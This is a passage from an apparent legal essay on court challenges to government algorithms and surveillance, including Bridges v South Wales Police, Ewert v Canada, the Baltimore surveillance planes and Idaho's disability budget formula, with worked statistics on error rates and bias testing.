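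The claimants won on another requirement of Article 8, that an interference be in accordance with the law. *Scottish Government's Named Persons scheme incompatible with Article 8* (Scott, 2016) reports that the court unanimously found the scheme insufficiently precise. Officials had to read the statute together with data protection law, and the cross-references between the two made it very hard to work out what information could be disclosed. The statute also did not require officials to tell the family about a disclosure. The court gave the example of a teenager's confidential health information, perhaps about contraception or a pregnancy, which could reach many public bodies without her or her parents knowing. Draft guidance offered more protection, but officials only had to take it into account.

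The difference between the two arguments matters to anyone who challenges a system before launch, because a judge can decide whether the rules are clear and contain safeguards just by reading them, but she has to predict how people will use the scheme to decide whether it will be proportionate in almost all cases. The example of the teenager was hypothetical, but it showed what the statute allowed, and careful practice would not have added the missing safeguard.

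The court invited submissions within 42 days on an order that would give the Scottish authorities time to correct the defects, according to Cranmer (2016), in *Supreme Court strikes down Scottish ‘named persons’ provisions*. In the meantime the information-sharing provisions could not come into force. The Scottish Government abandoned the statutory scheme in 2019.

### The meaning of "almost all cases"

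The court had stated the standard differently a year earlier in *Bibi*, a case about English language tests for foreign spouses. There, Lord Hodge said judges could strike down a rule only if it was incapable of proportionate operation in all or nearly all cases. A law that is justified 60% of the time would survive under *Bibi* but not under *Christian Institute*.

In *Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2022), the UK Supreme Court used the *Christian Institute* version. The case concerned a bill that the Northern Ireland Assembly had passed but that was not yet law. The bill would create zones around abortion clinics and make it an offence to try to influence people there who were using or providing the service. The Attorney General objected that protesters would have no defence of reasonable excuse, so a criminal court could not consider whether a particular conviction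 was proportionate.

The court clarified that proportionality does not always require a fresh assessment of each person's circumstances, because a legislature can write a general rule that is proportionate whenever the courts apply it. Seven judges unanimously upheld the bill. The zones were small, people could protest elsewhere, and the maximum fine was £500. Although no one had yet enforced the bill, the judges had evidence of how protesters had treated women at clinics.

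For an algorithm, the meaning of "almost all cases" again depends on the denominator, because a "case" could be a person screened or a person flagged. Suppose every one of the 1,990 wrong flags in the benefits example were an unjustified interference and every other result lawful. The tool would then act lawfully towards about 98% of the people it screens, which a judge might well call almost all, but 1,990 of the 2,440 flags, or 82%, would be unlawful. The law could therefore pass on the first reading and fail on the second. The second reading seems better if the complaint is about what happens after a flag, because people who are not flagged do not experience that interference.

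### A missing assessment in Kenya

A claimant may not have to predict a system's effects if the law requires the authority to predict them first. On 18 November 2020, the Kenyan government announced that it would issue a new national digital identity card, the Huduma card. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law group, challenged the decision in an application dated 24 November. Vellum's *What next for Huduma Cards* describes the group's main complaint as the lack of an impact assessment.

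In *Republic v Joe Mucheru* (2021), Justice Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya quashed the government's decision to issue Huduma identity cards because it had not complied with section 31 of the Data Protection Act 2019. Like European law, that section requires an assessment before high-risk data processing. The government argued that it had collected the data before the duty existed, but the court held that the Act applied retrospectively, according to CIPIT's case summary, *R v Joe Mucheru and 2 others ex parte Katiba Institute*.

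However, the order came late, even though the claim was brought early. Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed* reported that officials had already issued more than 10 million cards. An assessment at that point could do little for people whose data the state already held.

### The planes over Baltimore

In April 2020 Baltimore approved a contract for planes that would photograph about 90% of the city every second during daylight, so that police could trace people and vehicles to and from crime scenes. A community organisation and two activists sued on 9 April. They had less difficulty with standing than the claimants in *Clapper*, because anyone who went outdoors was almost certain to appear in the pictures.

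The trial judge refused to stop the programme on 24 April, and the flights began a week later. He relied partly on the programme's limits, since each person would appear as a single pixel, too small to identify, and the planes could not follow anybody through the night. The flights ended in October, and an appeal panel ruled for the city in November.

In June 2021 the full appeals court reversed that result by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. The majority relied on the programme's design and purpose. Police could identify people by following a dot in the pictures to a house, or by comparing it with street cameras and number-plate readers. If they could never identify anyone, the pictures would have been useless for solving crimes. The majority held that accessing such a record of people's movements was a search that required a warrant.

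Both the trial judge and the majority relied largely on documents and descriptions from before the flights. The judge looked at what one image would reveal, while the majority looked at what the police could learn by combining many images with other records. The majority's approach is more convincing, because the city was buying the combination. But its ruling came almost eight months after the last flight, too late to protect anyone from being photographed, though it could still stop the police from using the pictures they had kept.

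### What judges can predict without operating data

| Case | What the court could infer | What it could not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg's police power | Police could lawfully profile people with no link to a crime | How often they would do so, or how often the software would be wrong |
| Scotland's named persons | Officials could share confidential information without telling the family | How many disclosures would be unjustified |
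| Northern Ireland's clinic zones | The restriction was narrow and the penalty small | How police would treat borderline conduct |
| Kenya's identity cards | The government had skipped a required step | What risks an assessment would have found |
| Baltimore's planes | Police could reconstruct most residents' daytime movements | Whether the flights would reduce crime |

The inferences in the middle column are about what a power allows, how a technology works or whether an authority followed a procedure. Those in the last column are mostly about frequency or results. Before launch, claimants are therefore better off with arguments that do not depend on numbers, such as an unclear law, a missing safeguard or an intrusion that affects everyone.

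The lack of operating data can also favour the government. The German court accepted that automated analysis would help prevent crime, and in Hamburg nobody could have shown otherwise. If judges assume the benefits of an untested system, they should also be willing to consider its foreseeable risks.

A weakness of this kind of review is that careful drafting can satisfy it. Hamburg could pass a law that limits the police to their own files on suspects, bans self-learning systems and requires an identifiable danger. The law might then be constitutional even if the software the city later bought often confused people with similar names. The German judges recognised this problem in principle, saying that errors make an intrusion more serious and that legislators might have to require the state to monitor the performance of complex software over time. But they could not weigh the errors of a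 system that Hamburg had not yet bought.

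## Evidence that bias had not been tested in Bridges v South Wales Police

By April 2019, South Wales Police had used live facial recognition about 50 times without knowing whether the software misidentified women or people from ethnic minorities more often than others. In September 2019, the High Court held in *R (Bridges)* that the force had no specific reason to suspect that it did. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal held, on the same evidence, that the force had broken the law by not doing enough to find out.

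### How the system worked

The force called its system AFR (automated facial recognition) Locate and ran it on NEC's NeoFace Watch software. Before each deployment, officers put together a watchlist, mostly from custody photographs. The software turned measurements of each face into a template, a set of numbers it could compare with other templates.

Cameras on a police vehicle or a pole then filmed everyone who came within range. The software picked out each face, made a template of it and compared that template with those on the watchlist. Each comparison produced a similarity score, and any score above the threshold set off an alert. According to the High Court, the usual advice is to choose a threshold that gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. The force's own procedure allowed at most one false alert in 1,000. These rates are presumably shares of the faces scanned, not of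 the alerts, because about 72% of the alerts in evidence were false.

An officer compared the two pictures that triggered each alert. If they seemed to show different people, nothing more happened. If the officer thought they matched, he could tell colleagues nearby, who made their own judgment before speaking to, searching or arresting the person.

The system immediately deleted every template it had made from the crowd, along with the pictures of people who had not triggered an alert. It kept pictures that had triggered one for up to 24 hours. The ordinary camera footage stayed on file for 31 days.

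The force wanted to scan as many people as possible. It scanned about 21,500 faces at one rugby international and perhaps 500,000 over the whole trial, though some people passed the cameras more than once.

### Two days in Cardiff

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued in October 2018 with support from the campaign group Liberty. He challenged two particular deployments of the system and the force's continuing use of it.

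| | 21 December 2017 | 27 March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Queen Street, a shopping area | Defence exhibition at the Motorpoint Arena |
| People on the watchlists | 919 | 514 |
| Correct alerts | 8 | 1 |
| False alerts | 2 | 0 |
| Arrests | 2 | 0 |

The December watchlists effectively included everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. Officers did not intervene after one of the two false alerts, which suggests they approached the wrong person after the other. The correct alert in March identified a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's exhibition. Officers told the commander she was there but took no further action.

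Bridges said he had been within about ten feet of the van in December and had attended a protest outside the arena in March. He was not on any watchlist, so the system would have deleted the image of his face at once, and nobody could prove that it had scanned him. For practical reasons, the force accepted that it had. The High Court said it would have let him sue even without that concession, because he had been close enough to belong to a class of people who risked being scanned. If claimants had to prove they were scanned, a system that deletes its data quickly would leave them without the evidence they need to sue.

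### What the police and the experts knew about bias

Bridges argued that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never properly considered whether the NeoFace Watch software might produce more false matches for women and ethnic minorities. He did not allege that the software discriminated against anyone. The force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, before the first deployment, but according to Bridges it dealt only with direct discrimination. He was concerned about indirect discrimination, in which a practice that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage.

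Bridges's expert, Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, explained that facial recognition software learns from a training dataset. If that dataset contains too few people from one group, the software may produce more false alarms for that group or miss more true matches. The force did not appear to know what was in NEC's dataset, so Jain thought it would be difficult for it to confirm whether the software was biased. Jain could not tell either, because he had no access to the dataset.

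Paul Roberts, who worked for the supplier, replied that the dataset contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities from around the world. He would not disclose its exact make-up, size or sources, which he described as commercially sensitive. Jain answered that these assurances were not enough to show that the software treated all groups equally.

Dominic Edgell, a police officer in the force's digital services division, had reviewed 290 alerts from deployments up to June 2018. He found that 66% of the alerts for men were false, compared with 82% of those for women. He attributed the difference to two women on the watchlists whose faces had such generic features that the software often matched them to other people. The supplier calls such a person a "lamb". White north Europeans accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones. Edgell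 concluded that he had seen no bias.

### Two rulings on the same evidence

The High Court thought there was "an air of unreality" about the equality claim. The force had not known in April 2017 of any reason why this software might be less reliable for some groups, and even in 2019 the judges saw no particular reason to assume it might be. Jain had described facial recognition in general and said nothing specific about NeoFace Watch. He had argued that the force would struggle to confirm whether the software was biased, and the judges replied that the opposite was also true. They also relied on the officer's check, and thought it was enough, during a trial of the software, that the force was keeping its results under review.

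The Court of Appeal said this reasoning put "the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking information. An authority that has never tested its software will usually have no evidence of bias, so it can't rely on that lack of evidence to justify not testing. Liberty's solicitor in *Bridges v South Wales Police* drew the same lesson in a set of slides (Goulding, 2021).

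The judges traced the public sector equality duty to the 1999 report of the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which found institutional racism. Parliament then required public authorities to look for the unequal effects of policies that seem neutral, instead of waiting for somebody to prove discrimination. The court also held that a pilot scheme deserves no extra leniency. If anything, it said, an authority has more reason to gather information before or during a pilot.

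The High Court expected someone to give the police a specific reason to inquire, whereas the Court of Appeal was satisfied by evidence that programs of this kind can be biased. The High Court had not overlooked any facts, but the Court of Appeal's approach is more sensible because the force held the licence and the police photographs, while Bridges had no access to the system.

### Why the alert figures could not settle the question

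The Court of Appeal faulted Edgell's analysis because he was not an expert in the software and had counted only people who triggered an alert. Nobody knew how many men and women, or how many people of each ethnicity, had walked past the cameras.

That missing number can reverse the result. Edgell's alerts included 124 false ones for men and 84 for women. Suppose the cameras had scanned 250,000 people in all (an invented figure):

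| Crowd | False alerts per 10,000 men | False alerts per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 men and 125,000 women | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| 175,000 men and 75,000 women | 7.1 | 11.2 |

The alerts are identical in both crowds, but the software wrongly flags men more often in the first and women more often in the second.

The figures on ethnicity are even less informative. Only about three of the 208 false alerts involved people who were not white north Europeans. If such people made up 1% of the same imaginary crowd, the software wrongly flagged 12 per 10,000 of them, compared with about 8 per 10,000 of everyone else. If they made up 10%, it wrongly flagged about 1 per 10,000 of them, compared with about 9. With only three alerts, even a large difference could also be due to chance.

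Edgell may have been right about the two women, but his explanation does not rule out bias. If the software is worse at telling women apart, more women may be "lambs".

The force said it could not have recorded the make-up of the crowd because it deleted the data to protect people's privacy. The court accepted this but said the software might still have a built-in bias that needed testing, though it did not specify a method. Jain had suggested an extensive study of match scores for men and women, including scores that did not trigger an alert. The force could presumably have done this with photographs of people whose sex and ethnicity it knew, without keeping data on passers-by.

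### The officer's check and the supplier's assurances

The High Court had called the officer's check a failsafe, since no one would be stopped merely because the software had flagged them. The Court of Appeal held that the check did not discharge the duty. It reasoned that the duty concerns the process an authority must follow, so a safeguard against bad outcomes did not answer Bridges's complaint that the force had failed to obtain information about possible bias. It added that officers also make mistakes, especially when identifying someone they have never seen before, a danger that judges warn juries about in criminal trials.

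If the software wrongly flags one group more often, officers will examine more innocent people from that group, and the system will keep more of their pictures for up to a day. Even a perfect check would prevent only the wrongful stops, not the extra scrutiny or the storage of pictures, which supports the court's conclusion.

The force could not rely on Roberts's statement either, because it had requested the statement in response to the lawsuit and had not sought the information beforehand to meet its duty. The court did not decide whether Roberts or Jain was right about the software, saying this was not its role in a judicial review. It accepted that NEC might have understandable reasons for secrecy, but held that an authority cannot delegate this duty to a supplier. The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable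 bias.

The court seemed to treat the supplier's commercial confidentiality as an obstacle to testing for bias. Confidentiality does prevent an examination of the training data, but the kind of study Jain described does not require the supplier to reveal that data. Testing the software's results is also better, because a balanced dataset would not guarantee equal error rates. Confidentiality is therefore a weaker excuse for not testing than the judgment implies.

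### What exactly the police did wrong

A public authority must take reasonable steps to find out how a policy might affect people with characteristics such as race or sex. This duty starts before the authority adopts the policy and continues while the policy is in use. South Wales Police breached it by failing to inquire. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) notes that there was no clear evidence that it was.

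The judgment is less clear about how much an authority must do. In one passage the Court of Appeal says the duty requires reasonable steps and does not demand the impossible. In another it finds that the force had "not done all that they reasonably could". This sounds stricter, because an authority might take several reasonable steps and still omit another.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, also see the test in *Bridges* as arguably stricter than usual, since courts normally let a decision-maker choose how far to investigate unless the choice is unreasonable. In their view, the decision places the burden of testing on government, at least where there is a credible risk of discrimination. They leave open whether courts would still demand expert analysis of a new kind of algorithm that nobody has studied, or might ask for less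 until some evidence of risk appears. Demanding the analysis fits the purpose of the duty better, because otherwise an algorithm would get less scrutiny when nobody had studied it.

This ground avoids the statistical judgments that the Supreme Court objected to in *R (A)* a year later. The judges in *Bridges* could decide it without an error rate, because they had to ask only whether the force had tried to find one and whether its method could have worked.

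The duty also suits a challenge before launch. Someone who sued in the spring of 2017, before the first deployment, could have made nearly the same case with general evidence about facial recognition and proof that the force had not tested its own system. The benefits agency in the earlier example could breach the duty long before anyone discovered that its tool wrongly flags minority claimants more often.

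### Whom to list and where to put the cameras

Bridges also won under Article 8, because the force's interference with his privacy was not in accordance with the law. The Court of Appeal accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise its legal basis must be. It placed live facial recognition between storing fingerprints and DNA indefinitely and keeping written police notes about public protests. The technology was new, worked automatically and processed sensitive data about large numbers of people, most of whom were of no interest to the police.

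The legal framework consisted of data protection legislation, a national code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies. The court read these documents and found that they left officers too much discretion on two questions.

The rules did not clearly limit whom officers could put on a watchlist. One force document allowed "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. A later document left that category out, so the rules were inconsistent. The rules also did not clearly limit where officers could use the cameras. The force's documents described the kinds of event at which it had tested the system, but did not say when a location was suitable. They did not require, for example, reasonable grounds for thinking that someone on the watchlist would be there.

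The court suggested that clear rules on watchlists might largely settle where facial recognition could be used, because the police would then go where they expected to find the people listed. It did not write the rules, and said local policies could be enough if the force published them. But it thought the almost instant deletion of unmatched faces was so important that it hoped the rules would require it, not just describe it as current practice.

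Bridges's lawyer also asked the court to imagine the country's whole camera network connected to the software, so that the police could track people everywhere. He relied on a dissenting judgment that the legality of a power depends on its potential reach. The court refused to consider hypothetical future uses and said it would examine the interference in this case. Germany's constitutional court, by contrast, judges a law by the most intrusive use it allows. The difference is smaller than it appears, because Bridges won partly on the ground that the rules let officers put almost anyone on a watchlist, even though he was not on one and the cameras would have scanned him whoever was.

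### The data protection impact assessment

The successful claim about the data protection impact assessment added little to the ruling on discretion. The Court of Appeal rejected some criticisms of the assessment, finding that it did mention Article 8 and made clear that the system would scan large numbers of people. But the assessment was based on the assumption that the force could use the system without infringing Article 8. That assumption was wrong because the rules on watchlists and locations were inadequate, so the assessment had not properly dealt with the risks to people's rights.

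Even a careful assessment can therefore fail because it rests on a misunderstanding of the law. The case does not establish that a data protection assessment must examine racial or gender bias. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, complained that this one did not, but that complaint fell outside the ground of appeal.

### The arguments Bridges lost

Bridges failed to show that the two deployments were disproportionate. The Court of Appeal had already found the interference unlawful, so it did not have to decide this, but it gave its view because it had heard full argument. His lawyer argued that the judges should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras scanned on those two days, not only on Bridges.

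The court gave two reasons for refusing to consider everyone affected. First, Bridges had framed his claim around the use of the technology against him. If he had challenged a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, it might have been right to consider everyone. Second, the effect on other people in his position was as negligible as the effect on him, and the number of people affected did not give it more weight. The court said that proportionality calls for judgment and "is not a question of simple multiplication".

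The first reason matters mainly for how claims are drafted. The second is less convincing, because the courts added up the benefits. The High Court had counted 37 arrests or other outcomes during the trial involving people whom the police could not find by existing methods. If all the police's successes count but only one man's loss of privacy does, the police could scan millions more people without changing the balance. The comparison with people in Bridges's position also left out those whom the software had wrongly flagged. The system kept their pictures longer, and officers might have stopped them.

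The other unsuccessful ground concerned a policy document that the Data Protection Act 2018 requires for sensitive data. Both deployments took place before the Act took effect. The High Court had doubted whether the document was detailed enough but left the police to improve it once the Information Commissioner had issued guidance. The Court of Appeal agreed with that approach, and by then the police had revised the document.

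### Whether paperwork would be enough

The Court of Appeal accepted that once an authority has rigorously considered the effects on equality, it decides how much weight to give them. Because the equality duty is a duty of process, a police force could learn that its software misidentifies one group more often, record its reasons for continuing, and keep using the software without breaching that duty.

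The court answered that good processes tend to produce better decisions and make authorities accountable to the public. It also repeated the established rule that an authority must perform the duty "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind", not as a formality.

Opponents can also dispute a written test. Because Edgell set out his figures, Jain could explain what was missing and the judges could follow the explanation, even though the figures did not settle whether the software was biased. If a proper test had found a disparity, the force could no longer have said it did not know. Someone the software had wrongly flagged might then have sued for indirect discrimination, which the Equality Act prohibits separately, and used the force's own test as evidence.

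This is a good answer only if the record contains real information and outsiders can obtain it. The equality assessment of April 2017 shows how little a form can achieve. It was titled "Initial Assessment", but the force never wrote a fuller one because it thought the first had identified no concerns that needed investigation. The High Court accepted it as proof of compliance. On appeal, Bridges's lawyer focused on the force's continuing failure to inquire, so the Court of Appeal did not rule separately on whether the form was adequate when the force wrote it. Much of the useful evidence about the software, including the statements from Roberts and Edgell, existed only because Bridges had sued.

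### What the force could do next

Bridges had asked for declarations and damages. The Court of Appeal's *Order* (2020) contains three declarations, one for each successful ground, but no award of damages and no injunction against further use. Each side paid its own costs. The parties had agreed that a declaration was the only remedy needed, and the court preferred the wording the police proposed.

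The force was therefore free to write clearer rules, correct its assessment, investigate bias and start again. It did not appeal, and its chief constable, Matt Jukes, called the ruling "a judgment that we can work with", according to Professional Security. Liberty wanted a ban. Jukes told the Law Gazette that the force had commissioned academic research on bias in 2019, but that the pandemic had disrupted it.

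In March 2022 the force announced new trial deployments in Cardiff to test for bias (Jacques, 2022, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*). A year later ITV News reported that the cameras would return after a study had found "no risk of bias" (*South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras*, 2023).

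## Evidence from error rates and validation studies

South Wales Police lost the equality claim in *Bridges* because it had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased. In other cases the judges had figures, or had research that left out the claimant's group. Claimants with similar evidence won some of these cases and lost others, depending on what the law required them to prove.

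### An unvalidated tool and an inaccurate one

Validation means testing whether a tool measures or predicts what it is said to, for the people on whom an authority will use it. Suppose a prison service scores inmates for their risk of reoffending. Researchers could look up the release scores of people who left prison some years ago and count how many in each score band committed another crime. If nobody has done this for a particular group, the tool is unvalidated for that group. It may still predict their behaviour well, so a claimant needs the results of such a study to prove that the tool is inaccurate.

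Even an inaccurate tool may be useful. Suppose a study produced these results (invented figures):

| Score | Group A: reoffended | Group B: reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Low | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

If officials assume that a high score means a 40% risk, they will overestimate the danger from high-scoring people in group B. But the score does separate people with a 25% risk from people with a 10% risk. A court that asks whether the tool treats group B fairly may therefore reach a different conclusion from one that asks whether it has any predictive value.

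Small groups are also harder to study. If researchers could find only 40 high-scoring people from group B, and 10 of them reoffended, the rate would again be 25%. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, would run from about 14% to 40%. The researchers could not rule out that the score worked equally well for both groups.

### Risk scores for Indigenous prisoners

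Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess him. One was a checklist for psychopathy, and the other four estimated the risk of further violent or sexual offences. Researchers had developed and tested all five mainly on non-Indigenous people. Officials considered the results when setting his security level, refusing him escorted absences and deciding whether to recommend parole.

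His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, said that cultural differences probably made the tools work differently for Indigenous prisoners, but he could not say whether the bias was slight and tolerable or severe and intolerable. A 2013 study suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The government's expert said the tools were free of cultural bias, but the trial judge gave her evidence little weight.

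In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges held that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The Federal Court of Appeal had dismissed the claim because Ewert had not proved that the tools gave false results, or were likely to. The Supreme Court said he did not have to prove that, because the question was whether the service had taken reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information.

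A claimant may still have to show that the authority had some reason to doubt its tool. Ewert had strong evidence of this, because the service had known about the concerns since 2000. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, so it knew that the problem could be real and that research was possible. While answering Ewert's complaints, it said it would obtain an independent opinion on the tools, but never did. In 2007 and 2008 the federal courts dismissed an earlier claim by Ewert, partly because the service was reviewing its tools. The trial judge in the later case found no evidence that it had finished the research.

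The government also argued that a risk score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, only better or worse at predicting. The judges accepted that specialists might draw this distinction, but said the duty would then require the service to rely on scores that predict well.

Two judges dissented on the statutory duty, which they thought covered only accurate record-keeping, such as entering the right test score in a prisoner's file. They thought Ewert should have challenged the decisions about him through judicial review. Their reading would make the duty easy to apply, but recording a score correctly is of little use if the test does not work.

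### The same evidence under three standards

Ewert also relied on two rights in Canada's constitutional bill of rights, the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. All nine judges rejected both claims.

| Legal ground | What Ewert had to prove | What the evidence established |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty on accuracy | The service had not taken all reasonable steps to check the tools | It had known of the concerns for years and done no research on these tools |
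| Liberty and security (section 7) | Using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk | The tools might be biased, but by an unknown amount |
| Equality (section 15) | The tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk and led to harsher treatment | Nobody had measured whether they overestimated it |

Ewert's two constitutional claims each lacked a different kind of evidence. A study like the invented one above would have helped his equality claim by showing that officials overestimated the risk from one group. It would probably not have helped his section 7 claim, because the score would still be rationally connected to the risk. For that claim, he needed evidence that the tools were close to useless for Indigenous prisoners.

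The Supreme Court of Canada also pointed out that a biased tool might underestimate risk and endanger the public. It described wide gaps between Indigenous and other prisoners, with Indigenous prisoners held at higher security levels and released later. The court did not treat these gaps as proof that the tools were biased, but they made it more urgent to find out whether they were.

This outcome is somewhat uncomfortable because the service had failed to do the research that might have proved the constitutional claims. Still, declaring a breach of constitutional rights because a tool might be seriously biased would be a large step. The statutory duty addresses the uncertainty more directly, because the service must at least study whether and how far the tools work differently for Indigenous prisoners if it wants to keep using them. Depending on the results, it may have to stop using them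 on this group or change how it uses them.

Ewert won only a declaration, 18 years after his first complaint, and it did not overturn any decision about him. The trial judge had intended to stop the service from using the tools on Indigenous prisoners until a study confirmed that the tools were reliable, but the Supreme Court did not restore that order.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

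Between 2011 and 2015, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many teachers partly by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much a teacher had improved pupils' test results. The teachers could not tell whether their scores were right. Software from SAS compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance. The district treated teachers who scored −2 or lower as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated that way.

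Some wrong ratings were inevitable even if the software worked perfectly. If the chance errors follow a normal distribution, an exactly average teacher has about a 2.3% chance of scoring −2 or lower in a given year. Among 1,000 such teachers, about 23 would score that low by chance.

The teachers' union and nine teachers asked for an injunction against using the scores to end teachers' contracts. The district replied that they had to show an actual loss of their rights. Judge Stephen Smith held in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) that a realistic threat was enough. This standard was easier to meet than the "certainly impending" harm in *Clapper*. The teachers had good evidence of such a threat, because the district had made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and had cited them in its own records as the reason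 for proposing dismissals.

Smith distinguished a score's accuracy from its validity. He called a score accurate if SAS had correctly applied its own formula to the right data with working software, even if the score was a poor measure of good teaching.

The claim about accuracy rested on procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair chance to respond before the state takes away someone's property. Many of the teachers' jobs counted as property. Earlier rulings required the district to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. But SAS kept its formula and code secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, and still could not reproduce the results.

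A teacher could not solve this problem by checking only her own pupils' marks, because each score depended on other teachers' data. The district told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. Smith compared the case to one in which the government dismissed two air traffic controllers for using drugs. An appeal court had ruled for the controllers because their urine samples had already been destroyed, so they could not have them tested independently.

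The judge therefore refused the district's request to dismiss this claim without a trial. The teachers had a triable claim because neither they nor the district could find out whether the scores were wrong, though he did not find that any were. If the teachers won, he said, the proper remedy would be to end the policy, not to make SAS disclose its secrets.

The teachers' claim about validity failed. They argued that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational connection with employing effective teachers. Education Week (2017) reported that teachers of high-achieving pupils and of pupils learning English were among those at risk of lower scores. Smith held that even if all the teachers' criticisms were correct, the constitution let governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Under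 this standard, as under section 7 in Canada, a tool needs only some connection to its purpose, so even a large error rate may not be enough for a challenge to succeed.

Smith cited a Tennessee ruling that had accepted similar scores at a 68% confidence level, partly because a civil claimant needs to prove a case only to 51%. This mistakes the confidence level for the chance that a particular teacher is ineffective, when it describes how often a method gives a range that contains the true value. An exactly average teacher would still score more than one standard error below average about 16% of the time.

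The case settled in October 2017 without a trial. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs and create a panel to advise on teacher appraisal.

### The data behind Idaho's disability budgets

In Idaho, claimants obtained the records behind a formula and officials' estimates of how often it failed. The state uses the formula to set an annual care budget for adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community instead of an institution. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, funds these budgets. An assessor records each person's needs, and software adds or subtracts a sum for each answer. For one woman's 2011–12 budget, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because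 of her living situation, before making further adjustments.

Participants sued after the state reduced their budgets. ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* alleged cuts of up to 42%, without an explanation or any meaningful way to challenge the calculation. Sixteen people represented about 3,600 participants in *K.W. v Armstrong*. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes what happened to the records from 2009 and 2010 that the state used to build the formula:

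| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Original records | 3,512 |
| After removing plainly wrong records | About 2,210 |
| After removing unmatched Medicaid numbers | About 1,570 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

One of the faulty records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. Judge Lynn Winmill said the state had not used 66% of the original sample. That figure fits if the sample is counted as the roughly 2,210 records left after the first removal. The state left out about 79% of the full 3,512 records.

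The state answered that the remaining sample was large enough to be statistically significant. A large sample reduces errors due to chance, but it does not help if the missing records differ from the others. The state's own analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented, apparently because it had changed how it kept its database. If care cost more in that region, for example, the formula could set budgets too low. Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control.

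The faulty data alone did not show how many budgets were too low, so Judge Winmill relied on two officials, who estimated that the formula gave up to 10% or 15% of participants an inadequate budget. In a group of 3,600, that would be as many as 360 to 540 people. The state replied that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget. Winmill rejected this argument because one person's surplus does not help another whose budget is too small.

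The state had also let participants ask an official to reconsider the formula's figure, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. People presumably asked when they thought their budgets were too low, so 62% is not the formula's overall error rate. The 62% and 15% figures can both be right. For example, if 870 of the 3,600 participants had asked and 62% of those had succeeded, about 540 people, or 15% of all participants, would have received larger budgets. The state later abolished the reconsideration process.

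Under the due process test that Winmill applied, a court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Since some budgets would inevitably be wrong, participants needed a good way to correct them. But on appeal, they had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a term the state had not defined. Officials did not explain why they refused an increase, and nobody paid the care coordinators for helping with an appeal. Hearing officers also refused to make the state produce the assessor's scoring booklet, whose publisher wanted to protect its copyright. Without the booklet, a participant could not prove a scoring mistake.

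Winmill held that both the appeal process and the formula violated due process, the formula because it was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. His ruling on the formula goes further than the Houston ruling, because a formula that gives at least 85% of people an adequate budget would probably pass the test that defeated the teachers' validity claim. But Idaho officials had admitted that the formula failed many people and needed to be recalculated every year, and the state had not recalculated it or counted the inadequate budgets.

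The order gave the state 90 days to file plans to give participants access to the scoring booklet for appeals, find each of them a suitable representative, define "health and safety", and improve and regularly test the formula. Winmill did not require perfection or set a maximum error rate, and he told the state to work out the new formula with the participants' lawyers. A programme manager had testified that the state stopped testing or improving the formula during the lawsuit on legal advice. A challenge to a whole algorithm can therefore delay the research that both sides need.

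The figures could not prove that any one person would suffer serious harm. The 16 named claimants also argued that budget cuts put them at risk of having to move into an institution. Winmill did not decide those claims because they depended on each person's disability and the other help available.

National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* describes a settlement that gave participants a written health and safety standard, copies of their scoring booklets and clearer budget notices. The litigation continued, and in September 2017 the US District Court for the District of Idaho refused the state's request to dismiss it (*Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2017).

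### False matches among air passengers

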